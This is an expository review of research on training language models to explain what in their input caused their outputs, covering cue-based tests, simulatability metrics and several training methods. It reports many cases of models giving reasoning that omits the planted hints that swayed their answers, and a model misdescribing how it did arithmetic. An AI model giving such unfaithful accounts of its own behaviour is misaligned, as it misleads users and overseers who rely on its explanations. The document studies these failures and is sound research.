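# Training language models to explain the causes of their behaviour, and how far the training has transferred

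## What a causal self-explanation is and how its transfer is tested

A causal self-explanation is a language model's statement of what in its input caused a particular output, and therefore which change to the input would have altered that output. Suppose a model that screens loan applications recommends a rejection and, when asked why, cites the applicant's short employment history. Anyone who can run the model can check that claim by lengthening the employment history, leaving the rest of the application alone, and seeing whether the recommendation changes. Researchers have trained models to explain their answers in words since about 2018. By 2020 some were training for explanations that help an observer predict the model's output, and more recent work aims for explanations that pass checks like the one above. This recent training has often worked on tests that resemble the training data.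 It is much less clear whether it also improves explanations of other behaviours with other causes.

Current models commonly write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text before the answer, and readers tend to take it as the reason for the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 research papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. They estimated that 21.7% of the papers, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, based a central claim on the assumption that the reasoning text truly describes how the model reached its output.

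A model's explanation of its own output can be fluent and factually correct but still wrong about why the model produced it. Researchers distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what caused the output, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it sounds.

A causal self-explanation differs from a report of a general trait. A model that answers "yes" to "are you risk-seeking?" describes a tendency across many inputs. It doesn't identify which part of a particular input affected its output, or predict how editing that input would change the output.

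Accounts of internal computation are different again, because changing the input may not test them. Barez and colleagues cite a case in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. Some of its internal features resembled a lookup table for sums of numbers "near 36" and "near 60", while others did ordinary addition. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying digits. That description is inaccurate, but changing the numbers in the prompt would not reveal the error, because both methods give the same sums. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction by using "explanation" to mean a claim about behaviour that an experiment on the input can test.

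The term "self-explanation" doesn't imply that the model looks inside itself. A model might predict its own reactions from a general sense of how it tends to behave, as a colleague would. To test whether it draws on anything more, researchers train a second model on the same behavioural records and compare the two. A causal self-explanation is judged by whether its claim about the input is true. This differs from "causal faithfulness" in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), where the term refers to whether the model's answer depends on the explanation it has written.

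Barez and colleagues require more than this: a faithful explanation must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they combine. A statement that correctly names one decisive phrase can pass an experiment on that phrase even if it omits two other decisive phrases.

### Ground truth from edited inputs

Researchers cannot look up the true cause of a model's output, so they run counterfactuals, in which they edit the input and check whether the same model's output changes. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, write x for the input, C for a continuous span of it (the cue) that may have influenced the model, and x∖C for the input with C removed. If the model answers A on x and B on x∖C, the correct reply to "If the cue were removed, how would your answer change?" is that it would change to B. If the model answers A both times, the correct reply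 is that its answer would not change.

The label therefore describes one model at one point in its training. Another model, or the same model after further training, may react differently to C. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* concludes that researchers cannot compute correct explanations once and reuse them for every model and training step. However, Guo and colleagues found that older labels remain usable while the model's behaviour stays close to what they describe.

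Finding edits worth testing is a harder problem. Deleting a random adjective from a long request for a cover letter barely changes the letter, and changing "the boiling point of water" to "the boiling point of ethanol" predictably changes the answer. Neither edit tests an explanation, because an observer can predict the outcome just as well without reading it. Informative edits have effects that would surprise a sensible outsider, and they are scarce. To find them, Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, had a model write variants of benchmark questions and kept those on which the model under study and an outside model disagreed about the correct answer. Karvonen and colleagues say that most evaluations have stayed in narrow settings because it is difficult to produce varied behaviours together with experiments to test them.

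### The hint setting

Researchers usually get around the problem by planting the cause. In the hint setting, they add a cue (a piece of text that may sway the model's answer) to the input, then score the model's explanation by whether it correctly reports the cue's influence.

A researcher gives the model a multiple-choice question, and it answers B. The researcher then adds a cue, "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", and runs the model again. If the answer changes to A, the cue flipped it, and the item counts as positive. If the model had already answered A without the cue, the item would be negative. In many versions, an item is also negative if the model still answers B with the cue present. The researcher then collects an explanation of the answer given with the cue. The explanation is right if it reports influence on a positive item or no influence on a negative one.

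A model can give different answers to the same question, so comparing one run with the cue to one without can mislabel an item. Karvonen and colleagues therefore sampled each model ten times with the cue and ten times without. They kept a question only if at least 60% of the responses given with the cue agreed with the cue. They labelled an item positive if the cue raised the rate of that answer by at least 50 percentage points and negative if it changed the rate by 15 points or less, and discarded everything in between. Each test set held 150 positive and 150 negative items. Since the model's answer agrees with the cue on all 300, agreement does not distinguish positive items from negative ones.

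The cues pointed at a random option, including the correct one, so the negative items contain more correct answers than the positive ones. An outsider who knows the subject can therefore infer from a correct answer that the cue probably did not matter. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that this likely helped the strong outside model they used for comparison.

Hase and Potts cut every question down to two options, so that an answer can flip in only one direction, and pointed the cue at the wrong option 80% of the time. Even persuasive cues usually fail to change an answer. On questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, their training cues flipped the answers of the open model gpt-oss-120b 35% of the time, and the cues reserved for testing did so 16% of the time.

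The form of the explanation also varies. Some researchers check whether the chain of thought says that the cue influenced the answer. Others ask the model whether removing the cue would change its answer. This is easier in one respect than an open question such as "why did you answer A?", because the question already names the possible cause and the model doesn't have to find it.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Miles Turpin and colleagues, 2023) drew wide attention to this design. In one of its experiments, the prompt opened with worked examples whose correct answer was always (A). Models then wrote reasoning that justified (A) on a new question too, according to *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024), which Turpin co-authored. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by up to 36% in tests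 of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, and that the explanations never mentioned the pattern.

Chua and colleagues later searched by hand for admissions in 1,040 responses in which a model had gone along with a cue. They found none for most of the nine kinds of cue. The exceptions were a user's suggested answer and a faulty argument placed in the prompt, which none of the models they compared mentioned more than 14% of the time.

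Newer models acknowledge planted cues more often, though how much more depends on the experiment. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) cite another 2025 experiment, in which models trained to reason at length mentioned cues such as the professor's opinion in 59% of cases, against 7% for other models. Their own results suggest that this advantage may not extend to biases that nobody planted. One explanation they offer is that a model can easily recognise and describe an artificial cue because it is explicit in the prompt. If so, success with planted cues is little evidence that a model will acknowledge subtler influences.

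All these percentages cover only the items on which the cue affected the model's answer, so a model could score 100% by naming the cue as the cause every time. Training experiments therefore also need items on which the cue had no effect.

Zaman and Srivastava raise a different objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). The usual test labels a chain of thought unfaithful whenever the answer moved to the hinted option and the text does not name the hint. They argue that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and they applied other measures of faithfulness to the items that had failed the test. Their argument is a strong reply to anyone who concludes from the omission that the reasoning was a sham, but it is weaker when the purpose is causal self-explanation, because a reader who never learns of the hint cannot predict that deleting it changes the answer.

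Guo and colleagues also applied the design outside exams, to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The cue is whether the story is told in the first or the third person, and the output is a verdict on the poster. In another task, the cue is the user's stated role, such as fiction writer, and the output is whether the model refuses the request. The refusal task is harder because a second model has to judge from free text whether the first one refused. In all of these tasks, though, the researchers know the candidate cause in advance and have already chosen which behaviour to watch.

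### Counterfactual simulatability

A more general way to score an explanation is to test how well an observer can use it to predict the model's answers to related questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea, called counterfactual simulatability, into a test for free-text explanations. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model, regardless of whether it is correct about birds.

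Their procedure starts with a question, the model's answer and its explanation. Language models write several related questions, ten for each explanation in one of the two tasks. An observer, called the simulator, then uses the explanation to infer how the model would answer each one, or marks the explanation as irrelevant to that question. To keep this judgement from being subjective, Chen and colleagues framed it as logical entailment, where the simulator decides whether the explanation, together with common knowledge, implies an answer. Finally, the model answers the related questions itself.

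Explanations are scored on precision and generality. Precision is the share of inferred answers that match the model's real ones. Generality is one minus the average similarity between the questions the explanation applies to, so explanations that cover varied cases score higher than those that cover near-copies.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several steps of factual reasoning, GPT-4's explanations reached a precision of 81% to 84%, and GPT-3.5's about 77%. These figures are modest for questions with only two possible answers. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca and explained that pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco for religious reasons. But when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, it answered "no".

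Chen and colleagues also had people rate how plausible the explanations were. Precision and plausibility were almost uncorrelated, at about 0.01 to 0.02. Noise in the ratings does not explain this, since the raters agreed with one another at nearly 0.4. Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not make those explanations any more accurate about the model.

Precision alone doesn't show how often the simulator would have guessed correctly without the explanation, so later work subtracts that baseline. Mayne, Kang and colleagues, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, and they compare the observer's predictions with and without it. Hong and Roth, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), made the same comparison on StrategyQA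 with two simulators of different strength. Explanations raised the weaker simulator's accuracy by about 30 points on average and the stronger one's by about 15, since the stronger one already predicted well without them. The gains also varied with how the related questions were made. A simulatability gain therefore depends on the simulator and the counterfactuals as well as the explanation, and gains measured with different simulators are hard to compare.

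The hint setting is a special case of this scheme with a single counterfactual, the input without its cue. Hase and Potts treat it this way, using a simulator that takes the question, the chain of thought and the answer, and predicts what the model would answer without the cue.

### Accuracy and G-mean

Suppose a researcher plants cues in 100 questions, and the cues change 20 of the answers. The table compares three invented models on these questions.

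| Model's explanations | Influence reported on the 20 flipped items | Influence wrongly reported on the other 80 | Accuracy | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never admit influence | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| Always claim influence | 20 | 80 | 20% | 0 |
| Distinguish the cases, with some errors | 15 | 8 | 87% | 0.82 |

The model that never reports influence is 80% accurate, even though it is useless for finding out when a cue mattered. G-mean, the square root of recall times specificity, penalises this failure. Recall is the share of flipped items on which the model reports influence, and specificity is the share of the remaining items on which it reports none. A model that gives the same reply every time scores zero on one of the two, so its G-mean is zero. The model in the last row has a recall of 15/20, or 0.75, and a specificity of 72/80, or 0.90, so its G-mean is about 0.82.

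From the first row to the last, accuracy rises by 7 points and G-mean by 82. Accuracy also depends on how persuasive the cues are. If 40 answers had flipped instead of 20, and the last model had kept its recall and specificity, it would be 84% accurate, compared with 60% for the model that never admits anything. The gain in accuracy would then be 24 points instead of 7, but the gain in G-mean would still be 82.

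A recurring comparison in the literature is between two gains that Hase and Potts report, 35 points with planted cues and 2 points with more general counterfactuals. Their abstract calls the larger figure accuracy, but their results section gives it in G-mean and the smaller one in accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues cite the difference as evidence that success with hints overstates success elsewhere. They may be right, but the two numbers don't show by how much because they use different metrics.

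On the Reddit posts, Karvonen and colleagues asked two untrained models whether removing the user's opinion would change their verdict. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered "yes" almost every time, while the far larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B almost never did. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative items, both have an accuracy of 50% and a G-mean of 0. A model that always prints "no" may still give "yes" a slightly higher probability on the items where "yes" is correct. A third measure, AUROC, can detect this difference. It is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive item above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. AUROC can therefore rise during training while the printed answers hardly change.

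### Five kinds of transfer

Every training experiment tests its model on something it was not trained on, and authors commonly describe success as generalisation. The word covers very different degrees of transfer, depending on which parts of the test are new.

The minimal test of transfer uses items that were not in the training set. Guo and colleagues trained a model to explain how the string "Hint: A" affected its answers to some MMLU questions, then tested it on other questions with hints of the same form. Success on this test rules out the possibility that the model only memorised the training labels, but it rules out few other explanations.

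In a test with new cues, the wording or type of the planted text also changes. Hase and Potts used six cues for training and held out six for testing. The cues in such a split may still be similar. For example, a professor's opinion and a user's opinion both recommend an option, so a model could handle both by learning to look for a recommendation and mention it.

Testing on new datasets changes the questions around the cue. Hase and Potts trained one model on MMLU questions with cues and tested it on school science, everyday moral judgements and medical board exams. The subjects varied widely, but the cause to report was still a planted suggestion. Chua and colleagues tested a model on unfamiliar cues and unfamiliar datasets at once, though they had trained it to resist cues rather than report them.

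One test of transfer changes the format of the explanation but keeps the cause the same. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one-word explanations in several styles, built around the word in a text that most influenced the model's classification. In the counterfactual style, the explanation replaces that word with one that belongs to the runner-up label. Training in one style and testing in another shows whether the model has learnt which word mattered or only how to fill in a template. Moving from a yes/no question to an open "why?" is a larger change of format, and it matters more in practice because people who ask an open question usually don't suspect a particular cause.

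In a new setting, both the kind of cause and the kind of behaviour differ from those in training. For example, a model trained only on planted hints would have to explain why it invented a file name during a programming task. Karvonen and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction, training models on unexpected behaviours that arose from ordinary user requests and then testing them on planted hints. They state that, to their knowledge, no earlier training of this type had transferred to a setting held out entirely. Their test still used the same template as training, in which the model answered yes or no to a claim.

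## Early training for explanations that match behaviour, 2018 to 2024

In the first years of this work, researchers mostly taught models to explain their answers by training them to imitate human-written explanations. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added such explanations to the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, which contains about 570,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, a model must decide whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). In one pair, the premise describes a man leaning over a pickup truck and the hypothesis describes a man touching a truck. The correct label is entailment, and the annotator explained that leaning over the truck implies touching it.

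More than 6,000 crowd workers wrote the explanations. They saw both sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and explained why the label was right. Camburu and colleagues graded a sample of 1,000 explanations by hand and found an error rate of just under 10%.

Camburu and colleagues expected that models would find it harder to use shortcuts to produce correct explanations than correct labels. Earlier researchers had found that a model which sees only the hypothesis can guess the label correctly 67% of the time, because words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. Camburu and colleagues trained their own hypothesis-only models. One got 66 of the first 100 test labels right, while another produced about 7 correct explanations for the same pairs.

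Correct explanations are therefore hard to write without reading the premise, but the label beside them may still come from a shortcut. The main e-SNLI model encoded both sentences and passed the result to a classifier, which chose the label, and to a decoder, which wrote an explanation for that label. Training minimised a weighted sum of two errors:

L = α · L(label) + (1 − α) · L(explanation), with α = 0.6

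The label error is low when the classifier picks the correct label, and the explanation error is low when the decoder reproduces the annotator's text. Neither error depends on which input words influenced the classifier's choice. If the classifier relied on the word "nobody" while the decoder wrote the annotator's reason, the total error would be just as low as if both had used the same evidence.

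Adding explanations barely reduced accuracy (83.96%, against 84.01% without them). The researchers then graded explanations by hand for the first 100 test pairs, counting only those with the right label, and judged about 35% of them correct. They also ran the model, without further training, on two other inference datasets. Label accuracy was slightly higher on MultiNLI (57%) than on SICK-E (54%), but the share of correct explanations was much lower, at 2% against 31%. Most of the text generated for MultiNLI was nonsense or off-topic. The samples are small, and the grades measure plausibility, since "correct" here means a good argument for the label.

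In another version, one network wrote an explanation and a second network predicted the label from that explanation alone. The share of correct explanations rose to 64%, while accuracy fell by about two points. In this design the explanation does cause the label. However, the second network may respond to the explanation's form as much as to its content, since annotators often wrote "Just because X, doesn't mean Y" for neutral pairs and "X implies Y" for entailments. The explanation also does not show what in the two sentences led the first network to write it.

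### Contradictory explanations

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind!*, searched for contradictions in this second version's explanations. They turned each explanation from the test set into an incompatible statement, either by deleting "not" or by recasting it in the template of a different label. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep". They then used another network, trained to generate a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation, to propose a hypothesis that might lead the model to produce the incompatible statement. They ran the model on that hypothesis and counted a success only if its explanation matched an incompatible statement word for word.

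One premise described a man snowboarding in midair. The model explained that snowboarding is done outside when the hypothesis was that a guy is outside in the snow. When the hypothesis was that the guy is outside, it explained that snowboarding is not done outside and labelled the premise and hypothesis a contradiction.

The search started from 9,824 test items and found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. In a sample of 100, the researchers judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic, which leaves about 443 pairs, or 4.5% of the test items. The 4.5% is the success rate of one simple search, not an estimate of how often the model contradicts itself in ordinary use. Three attempts to find contradictions by hand failed.

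A contradiction between two explanations doesn't prove that either is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues point out that a model might detect a dog in an image when it processes one question and miss it when it processes another, so both explanations would describe the model correctly. In the snowboarding case, the second network received only the explanation, so the false statement did lead to the wrong label.

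Imitation has a deeper problem, because the annotators explained the correct label without access to the model that would later learn from them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that training a generator on human explanations does not guarantee that its own explanations are faithful. According to *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), scoring explanations by their similarity to human ones can even reward the wrong explanation. If the correct answer is A and the model chooses B, an explanation that argues for A will resemble the human text more closely than one that supports B.

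### Training explanations to help a simulator

Hase and colleagues scored explanations by whether they helped a simulator predict the model's answer. They used e-SNLI and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions for which other researchers had collected human explanations. Both the explaining model and the simulator were versions of T5-Base, a small language model.

The simulator's raw accuracy overstates the value of an explanation for two reasons. First, the simulator may be able to predict the answer from the question alone, so Hase and colleagues subtracted its accuracy without the explanation. Second, the explanation may leak the answer. An explanation that ends "so the answer is exhaustion" makes prediction trivial, even if it contains no reason. Human explanations leak too. The simulator could recover the answer from the explanation alone for about 85% of them on CommonsenseQA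 and 97% on e-SNLI, so discarding every leaking explanation would have left very little data.

They scored the leaking and non-leaking explanations separately and gave the two groups equal weight. An item scores 1 if the simulator is right with the explanation and wrong without it, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 if the explanation makes no difference. With LAS₀ as the average over non-leaking items and LAS₁ as the average over leaking ones, the leakage-adjusted simulatability score is

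LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Suppose that 90 out of 100 explanations leak. On those 90, the simulator is right 72 times without the explanation and 90 times with it, a gain of 20 points. On the other 10 it is right 5 times without the explanation and 4 times with it, a loss of 10 points. The gain over all 100 items is 17 points, but the adjusted score is only 5.

The adjustment greatly changed the real results. In one design, the model chose an answer and then explained it. On e-SNLI, the simulator predicted 99.97% of this model's answers, but the adjusted score was only 4.3 points, the same as for human explanations.

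Hase and colleagues then trained the explaining model and the simulator together. The explaining model continued to learn from correct labels and human explanations, while an additional term rewarded it for

α log p(ŷ | x, ê) − (1 − α) log p(ŷ | ê)

where x is the question, ŷ the model's answer and ê its explanation. The first part is high when the simulator can predict the answer from the question and explanation together. The second part penalises explanations that reveal the answer on their own. The term applied only to the explanations, so the model could not score well by changing its answers to suit the simulator.

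The table gives the adjusted scores before and after this training.

| Design | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains before answering | e-SNLI | −15.8 | −10.1 |
| Explains before answering | CommonsenseQA | −7.1 | −6.3 |
| Explains after answering | e-SNLI | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Explains after answering | CommonsenseQA | −1.3 | 3.1 |

Only the change in the first row is statistically significant, and that score stayed negative, so on this measure the explanations still misled the simulator more than they helped it. A second version of the training, which used reinforcement learning, was unstable and lowered both scores of the model that explains after answering. The best scores, 6.7 on e-SNLI and 10.3 on CommonsenseQA, came from a model trained without a simulator, which wrote a separate explanation for every possible answer and then chose among them. All the models were tested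 on new items from the dataset they had trained on, so the experiment provides no evidence of wider transfer.

Three of the researchers also acted as the simulator on 600 items. Their item scores agreed only moderately with T5's (rank correlation 0.29). Crowd workers rated explanations, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer.

A high adjusted score also does not show that an explanation names a cause, because the simulator predicts the model's answer to the original question and nobody edits the input to test whether the stated reason mattered. In Counterfactual Simulation Training, which Hase and Potts published in 2026, the simulator predicts answers to edited questions.

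In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova and colleagues studied models trained on human explanations, including those from e-SNLI. They inserted words that changed a model's prediction, then checked whether its explanation of the new prediction mentioned those words. For up to 59% of items, they found an insertion that changed the prediction but that the explanation did not mention. They were deliberately searching for such failures, so the rate on ordinary inputs could be much lower. Hase and colleagues had found differences in simulatability scores between kinds of model design, but when Atanasova and colleagues tested four designs of those kinds, they found no consistent ranking in how often the explanations mentioned the inserted words.

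### Causal Self-Talk

Another way to tie explanations to behaviour is to train a system so that its statements help to produce its actions. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, did this with a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from rewards for its actions and is not a language model. The agent moves through five rooms in a simulated 3D world. Each of the four outer rooms contains a duck with one of four tags, such as "dax" or "gavagai". On every trial the agent starts in the middle room with an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai", and it earns a reward if it touches the right duck. There is only a 10% chance that the tags are reshuffled between trials, so the agent does best if it remembers where it saw each tag.

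The standard way to get such an agent to report its beliefs is to add a decoder, a network that reads the agent's memory and outputs a statement about which room holds which tag. This shows that the memory contains the information, but the agent may not be using it. Roy and colleagues therefore distinguished two kinds of faithfulness. A statement is correlationally faithful if the agent goes to the room it names, and causally faithful if the agent goes to the new room when an experimenter changes the room in the statement.

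An ordinary decoder cannot have causal faithfulness, because its statements are not fed back to the agent. Giving the agent each statement as an input at the next time step allows the statement to affect behaviour, but training does little to make the agent use it, because the agent's memory already holds the same information. In the experiments, this change alone raised causal faithfulness only slightly above chance.

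Causal Self-Talk makes the statement useful by taking the memory away during training:

1. At time t, the agent has the memory m_t and produces a message z_t from it.
2. The training procedure replaces m_t with the agent's memory from an earlier point in the same episode. In all of the experiments, this was the memory from the very start.
3. The agent receives z_t together with its next observation, and has to continue with the old memory and the message.

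An agent that ignored the message would have to search the rooms again. Roy and colleagues tried three training objectives for the final step. One trained the agent to earn as much reward as possible after the swap, another to reconstruct the memory it would otherwise have had, and the third to imitate what it would have done with its memory intact. They also trained the messages to match the true positions of the tags, which gave the messages a meaning people could read.

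To test whether the statements caused the agent's actions, they injected a message at the start of each trial that placed the wanted duck in a random room, and measured how often the agent went there next. When the messages listed the rooms of all four tags, all three objectives raised causal faithfulness well above that of the decoders. Messages consisting of a sentence about one tag had weaker effects. For these messages, the reward objective worked best and imitation worked moderately well, while memory reconstruction either disrupted the agent's learning or failed to make the messages affect its actions. When the tags moved on every trial, injecting correct messages helped guide the agent to the right duck.

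This is direct evidence that a message can control the agent when its memory has been reset. Training always returned the memory to its starting state, so the experimenters had to reset it in the same way for an injected message to work properly. The test doesn't show how much the agent relies on its messages when its memory is intact and contains the same information. Roy and colleagues also caution that the reward objective may have succeeded because, in this task, accurate messages also earn the most reward.

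The messages are not full causal self-explanations. "The gavagai is in the blue room" expresses a belief about the world, but it does not identify the observation that produced the belief or a change to the input that would have sent the agent elsewhere. Training and testing also used the same rooms and the same task. Roy and colleagues left open how well the method would work in situations where the messages had received no supervision, and how to apply it beyond reinforcement-learning agents.

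### Explanation-consistency finetuning

In *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) finetuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on synthetic answers and explanations. They started with questions and explanations of the answers. For each explanation, GPT-4 wrote follow-up questions whose answers followed from the explanation, and Claude 2 answered them consistently with it. The evaluation included datasets that were not used in training.

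They prompted Claude 2 to stick to the original explanation even if it was wrong. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, and the approved answer to the follow-up question is that pigs can use them. The training answers therefore record what an explanation implies. To serve as labels for causal self-explanations, they would instead have to record what Llama 2 itself would have answered.

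The researchers measured consistency using the precision score from the simulatability test in a 2023 project that Yanda Chen also led. They tested the model on related questions and, for the unseen datasets, also on paraphrases of the original question.

| Test | Baseline | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Four training datasets, related questions | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Seven unseen datasets, related questions | 76.1% | 79.4% |
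| Seven unseen datasets, rephrased questions | 73.7% | 77.1% |

The abstract gives the first two gains as relative improvements of 10.0% and 4.5%, which are 6.6 and 3.3 percentage points. On related questions, the score rose on all seven unseen datasets, by between 2.7 and 4.5 points. Each score has a standard error of about one point, so each gain is somewhat uncertain on its own, but seven gains in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance. Results on rephrased questions were more uneven. PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, rose by 11.7 points and accounts for about half of the average gain. Two other datasets barely changed, and BoolQ, a set of naturally occurring yes/no questions, fell by 1.6 points, although Chen and colleagues write that every dataset improved on both types of question.

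The gains in consistency probably did not come from the model becoming more accurate, although a more accurate model might also be easier to predict. Consistency rose on three unseen datasets where accuracy fell, and the two changes were uncorrelated across datasets. Ordinary finetuning is harder to rule out as a cause of part of the improvement, because Chen and colleagues do not say whether the baseline model had any finetuning on the original questions and explanations.

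The results on the seven unseen datasets show transfer to new datasets within the same setting, and some of those datasets were close to the training data. They covered science questions and required common sense and quantitative reasoning, neither of which was part of the training. But the model was still answering factual questions and giving reasons for its answers, and the researchers converted all seven datasets to a yes/no format, which is also the format of StrategyQA, one of the four training datasets. The other three training datasets were medical, and the two medical datasets in the unseen group showed the largest gains on both kinds of follow-up question.

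Consistency also does not show that the stated reason caused the answer. Suppose a planted hint leads a model to a wrong diagnosis, which the model justifies with a true fact about a drug. The model could get a perfect consistency score by answering every follow-up question about the drug in line with that fact, even though removing the hint would have changed the diagnosis. Like the 2023 test, the score lacks a baseline without explanations.

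Training can also raise consistency without making any explanation more accurate. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the model explained its first answer by giving the release dates of two films, and it gave the same explanation before and after finetuning. The explanation's consistency score rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because the model's answers to related questions had changed to agree with it. The explanation became a better guide for users to the model's other answers, but not a more accurate account of what produced the first answer. Chen and colleagues treat consistency and faithfulness as separate properties and claim an improvement only in consistency.

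## Training the reasoning text to ignore or admit planted cues

When a planted cue changes a model's answer, the reasoning text usually gives some other reason. Training can correct this by teaching the model either to ignore the cue, so that the text no longer leaves out a cause of the answer, or to say that it followed the cue. Miles Turpin, whose 2023 experiments made the problem widely known, has worked on both approaches.

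### Bias-augmented consistency training

In 2024, Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to ignore cues. They first asked it multiple-choice questions without cues and saved its chain of thought and answer for each. They then added a cue to each question and finetuned the model to give the saved response anyway. For example, if the model reasons its way to B when nobody suggests an answer, the new prompt adds "I think the answer is (A) but I'm curious to hear what you think", and the training target is still the original reasoning and the answer B. This method doesn't require knowing whether B is correct, because the target is whatever the model does without the cue.

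The only kind of cue used in training was the user's suggestion. GPT-4 wrote 64 paraphrases of it, and the researchers varied its position in the prompt and added a negated form, in which the user doubts the correct option. They trained on about 10,000 of these examples, drawn from four sets of science and reasoning questions, and an equal amount of ordinary instruction-following data.

They tested the model on other datasets, using the trained kind of cue and eight others. They measured how often the model gives the answer the cue favours, minus how often it gives that answer without the cue. Two of the cues favour no particular answer, so for those they counted how often the model changed its answer. They also finetuned a control model on its own responses without adding cues, since finetuning alone might change how easily a model is swayed. The table gives these rates in percentage points.

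| Cue | Before | Control | After | Reduction from before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23.0 | 16.5 | 3.1 | 86% |
| Same question appears earlier in the prompt with a wrong answer | 35.5 | 27.5 | 10.3 | 71% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 49.5 | 38.6 | 17.0 | 66% |
| Black squares mark the right answers in the examples, then a wrong option | 51.7 | 34.2 | 21.2 | 59% |
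| Irrelevant fact about one option | 13.5 | 11.7 | 5.7 | 58% |
| Examples of bets that make the outcome look decisive | 34.4 | 33.4 | 25.0 | 27% |
| Wrong answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 33.2 | 31.5 | 24.5 | 26% |
| Argument for a wrong option | 66.8 | 72.0 | 59.2 | 11% |
| Order of two texts to be compared | 51.2 | 48.2 | 48.6 | 5% |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 42.5 | 37.4 | 26.6 | 37% |

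(An appendix table in the paper lists the figures for the irrelevant fact and the wrong argument under each other's names, but the researchers' discussion of the argument cue shows which is which.)

The 86% reduction was measured on new datasets with a cue used in training. The 37% average comes from a harder test, with both new datasets and new cues, and part of that reduction came from finetuning in general. Compared with the control, the average reduction on untrained cues is 29%, and there is no reduction for the order of the two texts.

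A cue's similarity to the training cue is a poor guide to how well the method worked on it. An argument for a wrong option is much more like the user's suggestion used in training than a pattern of black squares is, yet training reduced the effect of the argument by 11% and that of the squares by 59%. One difference is that the argument supplies reasoning the model can copy into its own chain of thought. Chua and colleagues designed that cue with such copying in mind, but they leave open why the method generalises to some cues and not others.

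They also tested an influence they had not planted, the wording of the question. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions, and the researchers measured how much the model's answers varied across them. Training did not reduce this variation. Its entropy was 1.01 bits for the original model and 1.10 bits for both the trained model and the control. GPT-4 scored 0.76 bits, so there was room to improve. Training the model to ignore one kind of irrelevant text had not taught it to ignore irrelevant wording in general.

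In the tests where the method worked, it changed the reasoning as well as the final answer. A cue can influence a chain of thought without being mentioned in it. In one case from *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a hint led a model to reinterpret an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay unobstructed. Such reasoning is hard to detect when it is coherent. Chua and colleagues graded 439 biased responses for coherence without knowing which model wrote each one. Coherent arguments for the cued answer made up 27% of all the original model's responses and 15% of all the trained model's.

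Without cues, the trained model answered 61.5% of questions correctly, slightly below the original's 62.9% and close to the control's 61.1%. Accuracy fell further, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistake exactly. A model trained to disregard what users say about an answer may also disregard it when the task depends on it.

### Removing an influence and reporting it

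Chua and colleagues present their method as a way to make reasoning more faithful, and there is a good argument for that. If the text never mentions the user's suggestion, and deleting the suggestion would not change the answer, the omission misleads nobody. On the unseen datasets, the suggestion shifted about 23 answers in 100 before training and about 3 in 100 afterwards, so a reader who assumed that an unmentioned suggestion had made no difference would have been wrong at roughly those rates.

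But the improvement came entirely from a change in behaviour. The researchers read 42 responses in which the trained model had still followed the user's suggestion, and none admitted it, compared with 4% of such responses before training. The trained model's recall and G-mean for this cue are therefore both zero in this sample. For the wrong argument, which still swayed the model on most questions, the admission rate was 4% before training and 6% after.

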